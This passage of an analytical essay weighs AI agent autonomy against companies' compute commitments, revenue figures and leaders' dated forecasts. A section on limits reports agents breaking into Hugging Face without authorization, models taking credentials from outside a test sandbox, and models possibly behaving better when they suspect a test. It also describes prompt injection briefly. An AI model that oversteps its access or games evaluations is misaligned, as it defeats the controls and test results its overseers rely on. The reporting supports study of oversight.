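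Regulators could also withdraw permission. In October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, and a car from Waymo's rival Cruise then hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

Software agents may not need as long as self-driving taxis, because they can practise on copies of a system and many of their mistakes are reversible. But a taxi has one main job, which people can define and test over millions of miles. An office agent might draft a letter and then change a payroll file, and a good record on the first task is little evidence about the second.

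### Responsibility, access and missing context

A taxi company that owns its cars and controls their software can hardly blame anyone else for a crash, but responsibility for an office agent's mistakes is harder to assign. Staufer and colleagues note that an agent made with a business platform is a joint product of the platform's provider and the business that uses it. The provider can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger to whom the chatbot had given wrong information about fares. The sum was small, but a company that expects to pay for an agent's errors has good reason to keep a person in charge of refunds, contracts and medical decisions, even when the agent is usually right.

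Security can justify limits even on an agent that makes no mistakes of its own. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection), and can do more harm if the agent has more access. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than endless requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to deny agents access to data and tools that could cause harm. Many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed did something similar. For example, one agent that investigates failures in live systems can read those systems and write reports, but only engineers can make changes.

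An agent may also lack information that its owner never wrote down. When people interrupted Claude Code, their most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey complained, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". A smarter model might infer the owner's wishes more often, but it couldn't infer a promise the owner made to a customer by telephone. Access to more of the company's records would help, but it would also give an attacker more to steal.

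### Whether the agent stays within its limits

All of these controls depend on the agent respecting them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had authorized them to do so.

Anthropic uses a deliberately weakened sandbox to test whether its models will reach outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newer model was both more capable and better behaved, so greater capability need not make an agent less trustworthy. Mythos 5.2 still overstepped in about one scenario in 32, but the test deliberately gives it the opportunity, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

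It could also be higher. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to raise the possibility that it was in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind won't show a customer how it will behave with a real database. Records of the agent's ordinary work would be better evidence, but a customer can collect them only by letting it work, with limited access and someone checking what it did.

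## Investment plans and dated forecasts built on the claim

AI companies are signing contracts for computing that will pay off only if customers buy far more AI work than they do today. With these contracts, the companies are betting on the last step of the scaling narrative, in which capable systems become autonomous. Their leaders have also predicted when this will happen.

### What autonomy is worth in revenue

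A developer that wanted to earn $350 billion a year from $20-a-month subscriptions would need almost 1.5 billion subscribers, each paying for an assistant that someone still has to direct. It could earn the same amount with agents that replaced 3.5 million employees who each cost $100,000 a year, if employers paid it everything they saved. If checking an agent's work took 40% of the time the employee used to spend doing it, no employer would pay more than $60,000 a year for the agent.

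The $350 billion is OpenAI's projection of its 2030 revenue, up from about $36 billion this year, as Stan reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year for four years. In the same presentation, from July, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030, and that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in. In February the company had given investors a compute target of around $600 billion, though that figure may have covered fewer kinds of spending.

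Anthropic's share price implies similar growth. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If the required revenue rises in proportion, Anthropic would need roughly $540 billion to $700 billion.

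Customers already pay a lot for assistants, so neither company needs every agent to work unsupervised. But other sources of income look small beside these totals. OpenAI's advertising, for example, was on course in August to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, about two weeks before the share sale. Revenue from July to September was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, as Nolan notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). An operating profit of $974 million had turned into a loss of $567 million.

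Anthropic's third-quarter loss is weak evidence against the business. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice and took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, the quarter would have shown a profit of about $1.4 billion.

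Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

The payments are spread over about two decades, according to Rijo, which makes the total easier to pay. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due in the next 12 months at $70 billion. That is about a year's revenue at the current pace, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It can therefore survive one disappointing year, but might not survive several.

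Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return, about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its computing bill no matter how little its customers use. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company told investors. But customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before.

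Kahn also reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so most of its computing spending was a bet on future models. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If so, the plan depends as much on AI doing research autonomously as on AI working autonomously for customers.

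### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI is further from profitability than Anthropic. Its revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). On the companies' adjusted figures, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made 15 cents. Anthropic's adjusted figure excludes items such as stock-based pay. The comparison is rough because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales.

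Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Some of this money is for things other than AI. These companies also make large profits from older businesses, so they can afford a mistake that would ruin a younger company.

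Oracle is more exposed. It had $638 billion of orders on its books but negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. OpenAI, one of Oracle's largest customers, has also agreed to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years and $250 billion with Microsoft.

Computing is in short supply in 2026. 鲍 and 张 quote Nvidia's chief executive as saying the company could meet only about 70% of demand, and Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late. But the current shortage doesn't show what demand will be when the last of these data centres opens.

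### A data centre that is two years early

A simple example shows how much depends on timing. Suppose a company builds a data centre under these assumptions:

- It costs $10 billion, all paid at the start.
- It runs for six years and is then worth nothing.
- While agents need supervision, it earns $1 billion a year after electricity, staff and repairs.
- Once agents can work alone, customers want more of them and it earns $3 billion a year.
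- Income arrives at the end of each year, and investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere.

At a 10% discount rate, a dollar received in a year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar received in six years is worth 56 cents.

| When agents can work alone | Value today of six years' income | Gain or loss | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | $13.1 billion | +$3.1 billion | 20% |
| Two years late | $9.6 billion | −$0.4 billion | 9% |
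| Not within six years | $4.4 billion | −$5.6 billion | −13% |

The delay turns a very good investment into a slightly bad one, even though the forecast was wrong only about the date. The example also assumes that income stays level after agents improve. If newer chips cut the centre's income by 15% a year, the project would lose about $0.6 billion even if autonomy arrived on time.

Who loses the money depends on the contract. If Anthropic has promised to pay for the centre whether or not it uses it, the owner gets its income on schedule and Anthropic bears the cost of the delay. If the delay lasts so long that Anthropic can't pay, the owner and its lenders bear the loss.

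### Altman's workforce and Amodei's 90%

In January 2025, Sam Altman attached a date to the investment case. He wrote in *Reflections*, an essay on his blog, that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change the output of companies. A fair test is whether agents were doing regular paid work by December 2025, and whether companies' output materially changed as a result.

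Altman's forecast was hard to get wrong because it said only what "may" happen. The first part came true, as businesses had agents in production and many programmers used one daily. The second part mostly did not. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed worked only briefly before a person intervened, and METR's trial from that August found modest time savings, though METR thought the true gain was larger. Anthropic's revenue then grew twelvefold in a year, so Altman seems to have been early by about a year, at least for software.

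Dario Amodei made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He named no company, so the natural test of the first prediction is new code across the industry in September 2025. By that test he was wrong. Even Google, which had good models and strong reason to use them, told investors in October that AI generated nearly half of its code.

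That autumn Amodei said the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. This was a narrower claim than the original, and the share of lines is a poor measure because AI tends to write long code and people often rewrite it. But the forecast was right about the direction, since by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Amodei said in the same conversation that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, so even a correct forecast about code would not have been a forecast of autonomy. In Anthropic's later study of Claude Code, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, which fits what he expected.

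### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. AI could already beat everyone at chess and recall more facts than anyone alive, so a fair test has to cover the range of things a capable person can do. By that test the forecast failed. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had completed only 2.5% of its freelance projects, and in March 2026 leading models still failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

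In January 2026, Musk moved the date, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that it might happen by the end of the year and no later than 2027. The new forecast is harder to dismiss because, since then, Levent Alpöge has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a computer-checked proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, and GPT-6.2 Astra has reached a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted harness. But in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for staff on any of its 11 tasks, so an ordinary employee of a small research group can still do things that the best models can't.

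### The milestones of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed of these forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In its month-by-month story, agents take over AI research at a fictional company and superintelligence follows. The writers chose 2027 as the single most likely year but thought it quite possible that events would take longer.

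| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents are unreliable, but score 85% on the SWE-bench Verified software test | Right about reliability. The best score was about 75% |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Plausible, perhaps some months late |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others, and junior programmers struggle | Broadly right, with small effects on total employment |
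| March 2027 | A cheap, fast AI codes better than the best people | Not due |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence | Not due |

The best evidence on the second milestone is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled by October 2026. But the scenario's figure covers only algorithms, and Anthropic redacted the estimates for those.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace from the start, the AI coder predicted for March 2027 would arrive in the spring of 2028. This date assumes a constant slowdown, which is unsafe because the scenario depends on progress speeding up as AI does more of the research.

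In December 2025 the group released a new model that forecast the full automation of coding several years later than its old model had, mainly because the group expected AI to help less with research before that point. In the spring of 2026 it moved its forecasts earlier again. METR's later finding bears directly on the December assumption about how much AI would help with research.

### Two forecasts that nobody can score yet

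In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Gartner did not publish a list of the projects that existed at the time or a rule for when a project counts as cancelled, and someone would need both to score the prediction.

A high cancellation rate would also mean less than it seems to, because companies try many cheap projects expecting some to fail. S&P Global found in 2025 that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its AI trials before they went into use. Gartner was sceptical about the projects, but in the same release it forecast that agents would make at least 15% of everyday work decisions on their own by 2028, up from none in 2024.

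Andrej Karpathy objected to calling 2025 the year of agents. In October 2025, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it was the decade of agents, and that they would need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern. A fair test of his forecast is whether companies in 2035 routinely give agents the same range of work as a new junior employee.

Coding has already changed faster than Karpathy's remark suggested. In January 2026 he wrote that agents had done about 20% of his coding in November and 80% in December. He had expected uneven progress, and tests of complete office work still support his forecast. But if one kind of work can change that much in a month, ten years seems a long estimate for other kinds, at least those where results are easy to check.

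### Sceptics who were wrong

Some of the clearest failed forecasts came from skeptics of scaling. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, and in November 2024 he took reports about OpenAI's Orion as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. Some evidence supported the narrower claim that returns from pretraining were diminishing. But his view failed as a forecast of AI progress, because the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose faster after 2024 than before.

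Experts with no stake in the dispute made the same kind of mistake. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Less than two years later, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier.

But Marcus also predicted, on 1 January 2025, that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases" that year. This was closer to the truth than anything Altman or Musk said about 2025. The sceptics' worst errors came from underestimating how well models would do on tests, while the enthusiasts' came from expecting people to be able to rely on them at work too soon.

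### Patel, Erdil and the meaning of the mathematics results

Forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. Patel shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

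Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla formula, is more skeptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. Matching the best researchers is a smaller task than automating the whole economy, and both forecasts could come true. The rest of the gap depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Patel's inference is a good one if progress in AI comes mainly from trying many ideas whose results are quick to measure. If progress comes mainly from choosing a few expensive experiments well, success with proofs is weak evidence, and METR's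 tests of judgement suggest a longer wait.

Erdil's view is less comforting to sceptics than its date suggests, because a one-in-five chance of such an event within about two years would justify a great deal of preparation. But that chance would be a poor basis for making loans that could be repaid only if the event happened.

### Revenue without many lost jobs

If agents were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment data should show it. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

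Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so by this count AI accounts for roughly 0.3% of the total. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. Investment made in expectation of autonomous AI may therefore have created more jobs so far than AI has eliminated.

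The count could be too high, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI for its cuts. It could also be too low, because nobody is laid off when a company stops replacing people who leave, as Klarna plans to do. Goldman sees signs of pressure on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, all areas where AI agents or image generators are widely used.

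Earlier research also found small effects in parts of the labour market. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Yale's Budget Lab studied the whole labour market in the same year and found no clear disruption. Both findings could be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce.

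The totals have barely moved because AI revenue is still small compared with wages. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year worldwide. American wages alone come to more than $12 trillion, over a hundred times as much. Even if every dollar of AI revenue replaced a dollar of American pay, total pay would fall by less than 1%. The effect would be larger if an agent did $5 worth of work for $1, so this is only a guide to scale. But an investor cannot tell from the low unemployment rate or the fast growth in sales whether agents will replace workers in 2030.

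### Does the money explain the forecasts?

Critics charge that the scaling narrative exists to raise money, and the sums are large enough to make the charge serious. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Eight days before pricing the shares, the company said it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The statement was a safety disclosure, but it could also make the shares more attractive to investors.

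The deals between AI companies and their suppliers add to the suspicion. The newsletter A Letter a Day describes how a chip or cloud company invests in a laboratory, which promises to buy the investor's chips or rent its data centres. The supplier then reports growing orders, its shares rise, and it can invest again. These deals are not improper in themselves, but they make a supplier's order book weak evidence of demand, since the supplier's own money funds some of the orders. If one company failed to pay, the losses would spread to the others.

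People's interest in a claim is still not evidence that the claim is false. Anthropic's customers spent $17 billion in a quarter, and most had nothing to gain from supporting its share price. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell models, yet it forecast dates as early as those given by people who do. Sceptics have interests too. Gartner sells advice to companies that worry about failed projects, and a critic who has predicted a collapse for years has a reputation to protect.

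AI companies don't always exaggerate their progress, even when doing so could attract investors. METR concluded that Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was accelerating its research. The spending commitments also suggest that executives believe much of what they say, because a company that expected agents to stay unreliable would be foolish to sign for $895 billion of computing. Sincere people often make bad investments, though, and much of this money belongs to others.

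Readers can reasonably give the executives' predictions little weight on their own and look for measurements by people with no stake in the result. METR supplied one for research inside Anthropic, though readers can see only part of the evidence. Nobody has done the same for ordinary customers. The companies have the best records of how often people leave agents to work alone and what goes wrong when they do, and they choose how much to publish.
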